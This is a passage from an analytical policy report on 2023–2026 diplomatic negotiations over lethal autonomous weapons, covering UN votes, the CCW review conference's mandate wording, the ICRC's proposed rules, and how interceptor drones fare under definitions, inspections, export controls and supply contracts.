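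Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but such resolutions are not binding. In its disarmament committee, 164 states voted for a first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 for a second in 2024 and 156 for a third in 2025. The figures come from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. No more than five states voted against any of the resolutions.

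### From the September report to the review conference

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so states had to decide what came next. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the Dutch draft rose from over 40 to over 70 at the March session, after a group of African states joined the call. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them. That is 52 percent of the convention's 128 parties, but decisions there require more than a majority.

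The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair said in a United Nations transcript. OECD's *US and Russia Block Progress on International Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2026) describes talks stalled by American and Russian opposition, while Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Both accounts can be right, because the objectors could agree to a text once others had weakened it. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes it this way and calls the report "heavily watered-down". Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so this is a participant's account.

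In October the General Assembly committee voted again, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total was almost the same as in 2023, so it does not show growing support, although campaigners present such votes as a mandate for a treaty. A vote in favour is also a weak commitment. The 2025 resolution, for example, asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations", which a government can support without accepting any limit on its weapons. Jurist cites a count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so at least 65 of the governments that voted for the October resolution had not gone that far.

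On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed a timetable, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting. Experts would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and present a draft protocol by the end of the year. The group included France and Germany, but the Guardian's report from the end of the conference lists both among the countries that preferred a nonbinding agreement. They may have changed position or been willing to negotiate without promising to accept a binding result.

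### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. In a video message, he asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda the same day in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

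The table follows the text as Løvold describes it.

| When | Wording | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported it; about a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Løvold blames the United States and Russia, but does not say which proposed what |
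| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Not named |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and nonbinding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then one without that presumption | Treaty supporters, as concessions to Russia and the United States |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | A further concession |
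| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions | Russia, reportedly |

Reuters saw a draft on Friday that asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). This closely matches Løvold's description of that day's text. The later changes were made in a closed meeting, and the account of who objected there relies on what participants said.

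Those participants divide the blame differently. Løvold's headline names both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept. The sequence of drafts partly supports both views. By 2:00 the text no longer promised a binding treaty, which both countries had opposed. Løvold mentions objections only from Russia after that. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

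The conference adopted the final text just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. It gives the group of experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework. Neither Jurist nor ABC News gives dates for the 2027 meetings, and the text does not adopt the Irish group's 25 days.

The change of verb probably matters less than one might infer from the night's arguments. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate was for a convention from the start. The Geneva mandate leaves the instrument's legal force open, so Russia or any other party can object to that separately from its content.

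The mandate is still a small advance on the one from 2023, because the experts now have to produce the instrument itself and not just formulate "elements of an instrument". Treaty supporters at least avoided a repeat of the old wording, "consider and formulate", which had appeared as an alternative on Thursday. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

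### Where the states in this story stand

The next table compares each state's vote on the first General Assembly resolution with its position three years later. Computer Weekly lists the states that opposed the resolution or abstained in the committee. A state missing from both groups either voted in favour or was among the 16 UN members that did not vote. The 2026 positions come from Jurist, The Straits Times and the Guardian.

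| State | Committee vote, 2023 | Binding rules, November 2026 | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | In favour or did not vote | Supports a new protocol or is willing to have one | None |
| Russia | Against | Opposed | Existing law is enough; the talks must respect defence interests |
| Israel | Abstained | Opposed | None |
| Iran | Abstained | Supports a new protocol or is willing to have one | None |
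| United States | In favour | Opposed | Voluntary norms are better; states should set their own controls under existing law |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | No individual statement reported | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | No individual statement reported | None |
| Qatar | In favour or did not vote | No individual statement reported | None |

Russia has cited military need most directly. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the experts had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports. A year earlier, a Russian diplomat told a UN debate that many delegations prioritised human control but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Neither statement mentions drones. Løvold, Jurist and ABC News quote no Ukrainian, Israeli or Gulf delegate citing the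 need to stop drones, although all these states had recently had to do so.

### Does combat experience explain the positions?

Experience of fighting off mass drone attacks does not explain states' opposition to limits on automation well, even though software saves defenders seconds and pilots. Russia and the United States blocked formal talks in 2018, four years before the first Shahed hit Ukraine. Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that around the time of the 2021 conference, both already rejected a binding agreement and wanted a "code of conduct" instead. In 2026 the United States still prefers voluntary norms. Israel also resisted binding rules before 2022, but combat could be part of the reason, because Iron Dome had been shooting down rockets since 2011.

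The wars may have hardened existing positions. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing two others on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American forces had not yet faced Iran's 2026 drone attacks, so the change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause of the shift.

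Ukraine is the hardest case for the theory to explain, because it was open to a protocol despite its experience against drones and its incentive to automate. Iran, which fires drones, was also open to one. The United States and Israel had used AI to help choose targets in their air campaign against Iran, which might have made limits more attractive to Tehran, though Iran has not said so.

Both positions are weak evidence of what the governments want. The talks work by consensus, so a government that privately dislikes a treaty can speak in favour of one if it is confident that Russia will object. Ukraine gains goodwill in Europe this way without giving anything up. The same may be true of China, which abstained in 2023 but told the conference it was willing to have a protocol.

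The Gulf states changed their public positions least. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained in 2023, after both had suffered drone attacks but long before Iran's much larger campaign. They have not publicly said that the campaign changed their views.

A better explanation for the opposition is the fear of accepting a limit that an enemy ignores. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Refusing limits gives an army an advantage over an enemy that accepts them and avoids a disadvantage against one that refuses. Each side therefore refuses, even if both would be safer with limits on both.

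This explains why a state would not restrict itself alone, but not why it would block a treaty meant to restrict everyone, unless it expects others to cheat or expects to win the arms race. Cheating is a real worry because the same interceptor drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that no inspector can see from outside. Russia and the United States, which both invest heavily in these weapons, may also think they have more to lose from limits than from competition.

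### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The argument for staying is that the states that build the weapons are there. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Brazil was one of the seven countries pushing for the fastest negotiations, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had warned on the last day that states could not leave "with empty hands".

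A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would mainly bind states that are not fighting with such weapons. Joining would be awkward for Ukraine, which would have to accept rules that Russia could ignore. Members might also leave if they felt threatened, as happened with the landmine treaty, which states negotiated outside the CCW. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it after Russia invaded Ukraine because they wanted mines for their own borders.

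The first argument for leaving the CCW is its record. After 13 years, it has produced a mandate that, in Løvold's view, gives Russia and the United States a veto over any future binding rules. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. She dismissed an American proposal to spend five years settling a mandate.

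Talks in the General Assembly would also be open to every UN member, Human Rights Watch (2024) points out, while the CCW can exclude states that have not joined it. On the last day in Geneva, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several such states.

Participation is a problem in other forums too. The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on military AI, which will continue in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security. The organisers did not invite Russia, and the United States and China declined to sign this year's declaration. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that UN talks on military AI in 2026, which covered options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, also ended without consensus.

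Treaty supporters have threatened to leave the CCW before. After the 2021 failure, Fortune (2021) reported that some saw the best opportunity in years for action outside the CCW, and ministers from Austria and New Zealand called for new international law. Five years later, both countries were among the seven in Geneva asking the CCW to negotiate. They were evidently still willing to accept long delays to keep the military powers in the talks.

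Russia's participation in the CCW talks may be worth less than those who value it think. Even if Russia did not block a protocol, it would not have to ratify it. Russia's role in drafting the text might influence Russian conduct but would more certainly weaken the text.

States can also use both forums in turn. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within a week. The experts could likewise draft a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and a majority in the General Assembly could adopt it if Russia objected. The 98 states that are at least open to a binding instrument make up about half of the UN's members, and abstentions would not count against them. Such a vote would also show the positions of Ukraine, China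 and the Gulf states more clearly than their statements in Geneva, because they could no longer rely on Russia to stop the treaty.

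## Whether interceptor drones can be regulated as autonomous weapons

States negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons will have to decide whether it covers interceptor drones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has made the most detailed proposal. The proposed rules would not restrict piloted interceptor drones but would make fully automatic ones very hard to use over cities, where people most need protection.

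### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. Its sensors measure features such as heat, shape or speed, and it strikes whatever matches a stored "target profile". The person who activates it therefore cannot know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. These weapons do not need AI, and the ICRC counts landmines among them.

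The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, for example because the software keeps learning after activation. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. A soldier who surrenders is immediately protected from attack, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not risk breaking the law.

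Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on their targets, the area and time in which they operate, and the scale of their attacks. Users would have to keep them away from civilians and civilian objects, supervise them, and be able to intervene and switch them off. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would permit attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A Shahed would qualify because it is always a weapon, but a bus full of soldiers would not, because it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

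The limits are strict because the ICRC expects commanders to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is realistic only if there are few possible strikes. An interceptor drone's battery limits its flight to about 20 minutes. But with a reach of 30 kilometres, it could still attack anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, more than three times the area of Bahrain, so it would need a tighter limit than its range.

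### How the rules classify three defences

The table applies the ICRC's proposal to three defences against drones, alongside the text that the UN expert group adopted in September 2026 and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Of the latter two, only the directive is binding, and it applies to the American armed forces. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by their sophistication.

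| Defence | ICRC proposal | Expert text | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted interceptor drone with terminal guidance | Not autonomous | Not autonomous if a person chose the target | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised automatic gun or missile battery | Autonomous; legal within limits | Probably autonomous, since it could also kill an aircrew | Autonomous, human-supervised |
| Fully automatic interceptor drone over a city | Autonomous; probably illegal with civilians below | Unclear | Autonomous; needs approval by senior officials |

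The piloted drone is the easiest to classify because a person picks the target. The ICRC specifically excludes from its definition of autonomous weapons those whose only autonomy is in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined. The classification changes if the software can switch targets, because if it loses a Shahed in cloud and locks on to another drone, the software has selected the second target. A maker could avoid this by programming the drone to break off when it loses its original target.

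Under the expert text, a person can also choose a group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. An order to attack five drones on a radar screen would keep the weapon outside the definition, but an order to attack any Shahed that enters an area would not. According to another United Nations transcript, a delegation objected to draft wording that would have required people to determine the moment of engagement too. That wording might have classified a piloted drone as an autonomous weapon, since terminal guidance controls the final seconds of its flight.

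Guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, even though an operator can usually stop them. An Iron Dome battery is not one if its operator must approve each shot. But classification under the expert text depends on what a system can do, so a battery with an automatic mode might count even if its crew never uses that mode. Human supervisors also need time to decide, and Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that autonomous weapons may have to work at human speed for people to keep control of them.

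The rules differ most on fully automatic interceptor drones over cities. Read literally, the ICRC's limit on civilian presence prohibits them, along with any battery that fires automatically to defend a city. Under a more lenient reading, only civilians whom an interception might endanger would count, and the drones would be allowed over the sea or desert. The directive has no such geographical rule, and senior officials could approve the drones after a review.

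*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the expert text's final definition, which covers systems able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The June draft did not include the phrase about loss of life. Destroying an uncrewed drone normally kills nobody, so a government could argue that the definition excludes an interceptor drone whose software recognises only Shaheds. The chair's explanation supports the opposite view if the same drone could also attack something with people in it. Under either reading, it is unclear whether deaths from falling debris count.

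Sari also points out that the definition covers components "operating together" with a weapon, which could include parts of a sensor network that are not weapons themselves. On that reading, the microphones that guide Ukraine's crews might become part of an autonomous weapon once someone connected them to an automatic interceptor drone. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment they had bought only to listen for engines.

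Even a weapon that clearly falls within the expert text would face looser rules than the ICRC wants. The ICRC complains that the draft contained no ban on targeting people and no longer limited attacks to objects that are military by nature. The draft did require that only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission and that someone could deactivate it, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep both requirements. When states discussed the final report, Russia insisted that each state should decide what forms human control takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The experts, who must produce an instrument by the end of 2028, have yet to settle most of this argument.

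### Should defence against drones be exempt?

Supporters of an exemption can argue that an attacking drone has nobody on board, and that a delay in shooting it down may kill people on the ground. The ICRC accepts that attacks on missiles and similar objects carry much less risk of hitting something civilian. Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised systems from the special review by senior officials if the systems defend crewed bases or vessels against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment.

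The law of war has no general exemption for defenders. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The duties to verify a target and avoid excessive harm to civilians therefore apply to interceptions too. The chair of the expert group said in September that the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and did not adopt them.

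An exemption for all attacks on machines would be far too broad. Israel's Harpy drone, which Sari describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on a match. The radars it attacks are machines, but they usually have crews. The exemption would have to be limited to attacks on uncrewed aircraft in flight.

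Even a narrow exemption could spread the technology for other uses. Terminal guidance steers a drone towards whatever its model was trained to recognise, so with a different model the same drone could attack vehicles or people. The first interceptor drones were ordinary attack drones that pilots aimed at aircraft, and an army could turn interceptors back into attack drones. Makers can program a drone not to attack below a certain height, which would prevent some accidents and careless use, but an army with its own programmers could remove that limit.

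Misidentified aircraft are a more immediate danger. Speed alone does not distinguish an airliner from an attacking drone, because an airliner coming in to land flies at about 260 km/h, faster than an ordinary Shahed but slower than a jet-powered one. If a Gulf airport handled 1,000 flights a day and the software mistook one in 100,000 for an attacking drone, a fully automatic defence would fire at an airliner about once every 100 days. If a person had to approve each shot and caught nine mistakes in ten, the defence would still fire at an airliner about once every 1,000 days. Neither rate is tolerable, so the defenders would also have to check transponders and flight plans, or close the airspace during raids.

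People make the same mistake without automation, as when an Iranian air defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a missile in January 2020 and killed all 176 people on board. In 2003 an American Patriot crew fired on a British Tornado after their system classified it as a missile, killing both airmen. Human approval reduces the risk only if the person has time to assess the target and some information besides the software's classification.

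Debris is a danger even when the software identifies the target correctly. If air resistance is ignored, a drone that loses power at height h while flying level at speed v travels this far before it hits the ground:

distance = v × √(2h/g)

A Shahed shot down at 185 km/h and a height of 2 kilometres would land about 1 kilometre further on. A jet-powered drone shot down at 600 km/h and 4 kilometres would travel nearly 5 kilometres. Loose fragments would fall shorter, while a damaged drone that still glides could go further. In the earlier example with a two-minute launch delay, the interceptor drone met the Shahed 14.7 kilometres from the defended site and the jet-powered drone 3.3 kilometres from it. The Shahed's wreckage would fall well short of the site, but the jet-powered drone's could land on it. Someone then has to judge whether shooting the drone down there is better than letting it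 fly on, which depends on what lies below and where the drone is heading.

Geofencing, software that confines a drone or its attacks to set boundaries on a map, could keep interceptions away from homes. It suits the Gulf states because many Iranian drones have to cross the sea to reach them and could be intercepted there. However, spoofing can give the interceptor a false position, so it would need a second way to navigate or would have to break off its attack when its instruments give conflicting readings.

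Sari supports this kind of automatic restraint but thinks the ICRC is wrong to want every legal judgement made before activation. At that point the weapon has not found a target, so nobody can verify it. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the next object the sensor detects will be a launcher or an ice-cream van. Software has to make that last check unless a person approves the target after the weapon finds it, which Sari considers too slow to be useful. Sari also doubts that current software can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The weapon could instead be programmed to break off any attack that would require it to make that judgement.

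This would make many weapons much less useful, but it would affect an interceptor drone less over the open sea, where few civilians are at risk and a crew may have time to try again. Over a city, the drone would have to break off its attack so often that a piloted drone would usually be the better choice. Sari is right that the ICRC asks for more certainty than anyone can have before launch. The ICRC's limits on area and targets are still useful because they reduce the number of ways the software's last check can go wrong.

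The broadest objection is that a good defence makes attack safer. A government that expects to stop most of the retaliation has less reason to hold back from striking first. The war with Iran provides some evidence for this, since Trump reportedly shelved plans to escalate in July partly because missile stocks were low. But a good defence can also prevent deaths that a government would be under pressure to avenge. Both effects depend on how well the defence works, not on whether it is automatic, so this objection is a poor reason to regulate interceptor drones as autonomous weapons.

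### What an inspector could verify

An inspector can measure a drone's size, range and warhead, but cannot tell from the outside whether its software waits for a person's approval. Reading the source code would help, but Türkiye said on the record in September that nothing in the expert report should require states to share source code or training data. Even a thorough review would cover only one version of the software, and a crew can install another in minutes.

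Inspectors could learn more by testing how a drone responds when a light aircraft flies past its sensors or a target appears outside its permitted area. The maker could also fit a chip that runs only software with the maker's digital signature and records each human approval. These records would help to reconstruct an accident if the owner handed them over. But none of this would reveal an undeclared stock of drones with different computers, so states can check how a particular drone behaves far more easily than they can check that an army has no automatic version.

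Frequent updates make testing harder. The ICRC wants states to test these weapons in realistic and varied conditions, but a maker that revises its recognition model every few weeks would have to repeat at least part of the tests each time. Ukraine's customers are paying partly for fast updates, which a strict testing rule would slow.

Rules can have an effect without inspections. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, yet no state openly equips its forces with these lasers. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, whereas automatic interceptor drones could save them seconds and reduce the number of pilots they need every night.

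### What export controls cover

Export controls might succeed where inspections would struggle, because suppliers have access to the drone and its software before delivery. But the main international arrangements classify weapons by their physical properties or military design, not by whether a person decides to fire. The table shows how they apply to what a supplier of counter-drone expertise sells.

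| Control | Small interceptor drone | Software | Combat recordings | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No, range too short | No, for such a drone | No | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes, as a military uncrewed aircraft | Yes, if specially designed for it | Unclear | Technical help and training, in part |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| National licences | Usually | Usually | Depends on the country | Often |

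The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states, formed in 1987. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. They have more discretion over systems with the same range and a smaller payload. The Sting, a cheap interceptor drone, covers about 93 kilometres when it flies at 280 km/h for 20 minutes, so it is well below the 300-kilometre threshold and the regime does not cover it. The Shahed, with a range of up to 2,000 kilometres and a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms, falls under the looser rule. Even for the Shahed, the regime has had little effect, because Iran is not a member and Russia, which is, bought and copied the drone anyway.

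The Wassenaar Arrangement covers more. Its 42 members, including Ukraine, Russia and the United States, agree on lists of military and dual-use goods that each of them should control. The military list includes uncrewed aircraft designed or modified for military use, and the software and technology for them. "Technology" can include training and consulting as well as drawings. A library of engine sounds is harder to classify because it may count as technical data for a weapon or only as recordings.

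Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Israel, China and the Gulf states are not members, although Israel follows much of the arrangement's control list. Members can change the list only by consensus, so Russia could block an entry for autonomous weapons here too.

The Arms Trade Treaty is binding and forbids exports that a government knows would be used for war crimes. It covers eight types of conventional arms, including "missiles and missile launchers". A UN register of arms transfers sets the minimum scope of that category. It includes remotely piloted aircraft with the characteristics of missiles and a range of at least 25 kilometres, but excludes ground-to-air missiles. The Bullet reaches only 17 to 20 kilometres, so it falls outside this minimum. A P1-Sun that reaches 30 kilometres would be covered if classed as a remotely piloted missile,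 but not if classed as a ground-to-air one. The treaty also exempts weapons that a state moves abroad for its own forces, as Israel did with Iron Dome. By 2025 Ukraine, Israel and the Emirates had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar had not signed.

National licences fill most of these gaps. Ukraine requires permits for services and technology as well as weapons, and American law treats training foreigners to use weapons as an export that needs a licence. Governments can attach almost any condition to such permits. But a licence does little to restrain the government that issues it, and Kyiv's decision to send 228 specialists to the Gulf was political.

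The expert text adds nothing on transfers. Armenia told the group it would have welcomed a mention of the risk that buyers pass these weapons on, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related issues because delegations could not agree on how strongly to word it. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

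### Writing human control into a contract

A supplier can set limits on the use of interceptor drones in its sales contracts without waiting for a treaty. According to a notice from the UN's disarmament office for an event by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, procurement is the stage at which buyers specify how people and machines will work together (UNODA, 2026). A contract could require a person to approve each target, restrict automatic attacks to uncrewed aircraft in a set area, and forbid the buyer to retrain the software on vehicles or people. It could also require the buyer to keep records of approvals and share them after an accident.

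Sales conditions that require human control have partial precedents. Since 2015 the United States has asked buyers of its armed drones to promise to use them lawfully, though not to keep a person in control of each attack. SpaceX's plan to let only verified Starlink terminals connect shows that a supplier can enforce a rule by technical means after delivery. A Ukrainian company could similarly send updates only to drones that still run the approved software. This would also protect the company's designs and keep the buyer dependent on it, so the company would have a commercial reason to enforce human control.

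The condition would still cost the supplier something, as the invented bargain from the start shows. With an equal split, Supplier A charged $30 million a month for a defence that cost it $20 million and prevented $80 million of damage, while the buyer could have gained $40 million by choosing Supplier B. Suppose a human-approval rule slows A's defence, so that it prevents only $70 million of damage. The total gain falls from $60 million to $50 million, and the new price is

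20 + ½ (50 − 40) = $25 million

A's profit drops from $10 million to $5 million, and A would make no profit if the rule reduced its protection by $20 million. But if B accepts the same rule and its protection also falls by $10 million, the buyer's outside option falls to $30 million. A's price is then 20 + ½ (50 − 30), or $30 million, the same as without the rule. The buyer bears the whole loss, through weaker protection. A supplier therefore has much more to lose by imposing the rule alone than by agreeing on it with its competitors.

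For Ukraine the loss could be larger than the example suggests. The Emirates' first deliveries reportedly ran into a shortage of operators, and requiring an operator for every attack would make that shortage worse. American and European companies could offer more automation. Kyiv would also use up bargaining power that it would rather use to get Patriot missiles, and customers might ask why they should accept limits that Ukraine does not apply to its own forces. Ukraine would lose less by setting conditions on where the drones may attack automatically and what they may attack, because the buyer would keep most of the protection it wants.

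No published agreement between Ukraine or Israel and a Gulf state contains a human-control condition, although the full texts of the Drone Deals are not public and one of them may include it. Ukraine's export rules set conditions on quantities, resale and designs, but not on human control. The Washington Institute recommends "responsible technology-transfer rules" for cooperation between Ukraine and the Gulf, which could include such a condition. The commercial contracts that are supposed to follow the Drone Deals would be a more natural place for it than the deals themselves, because the contracts will specify the drones and software that the buyer receives.
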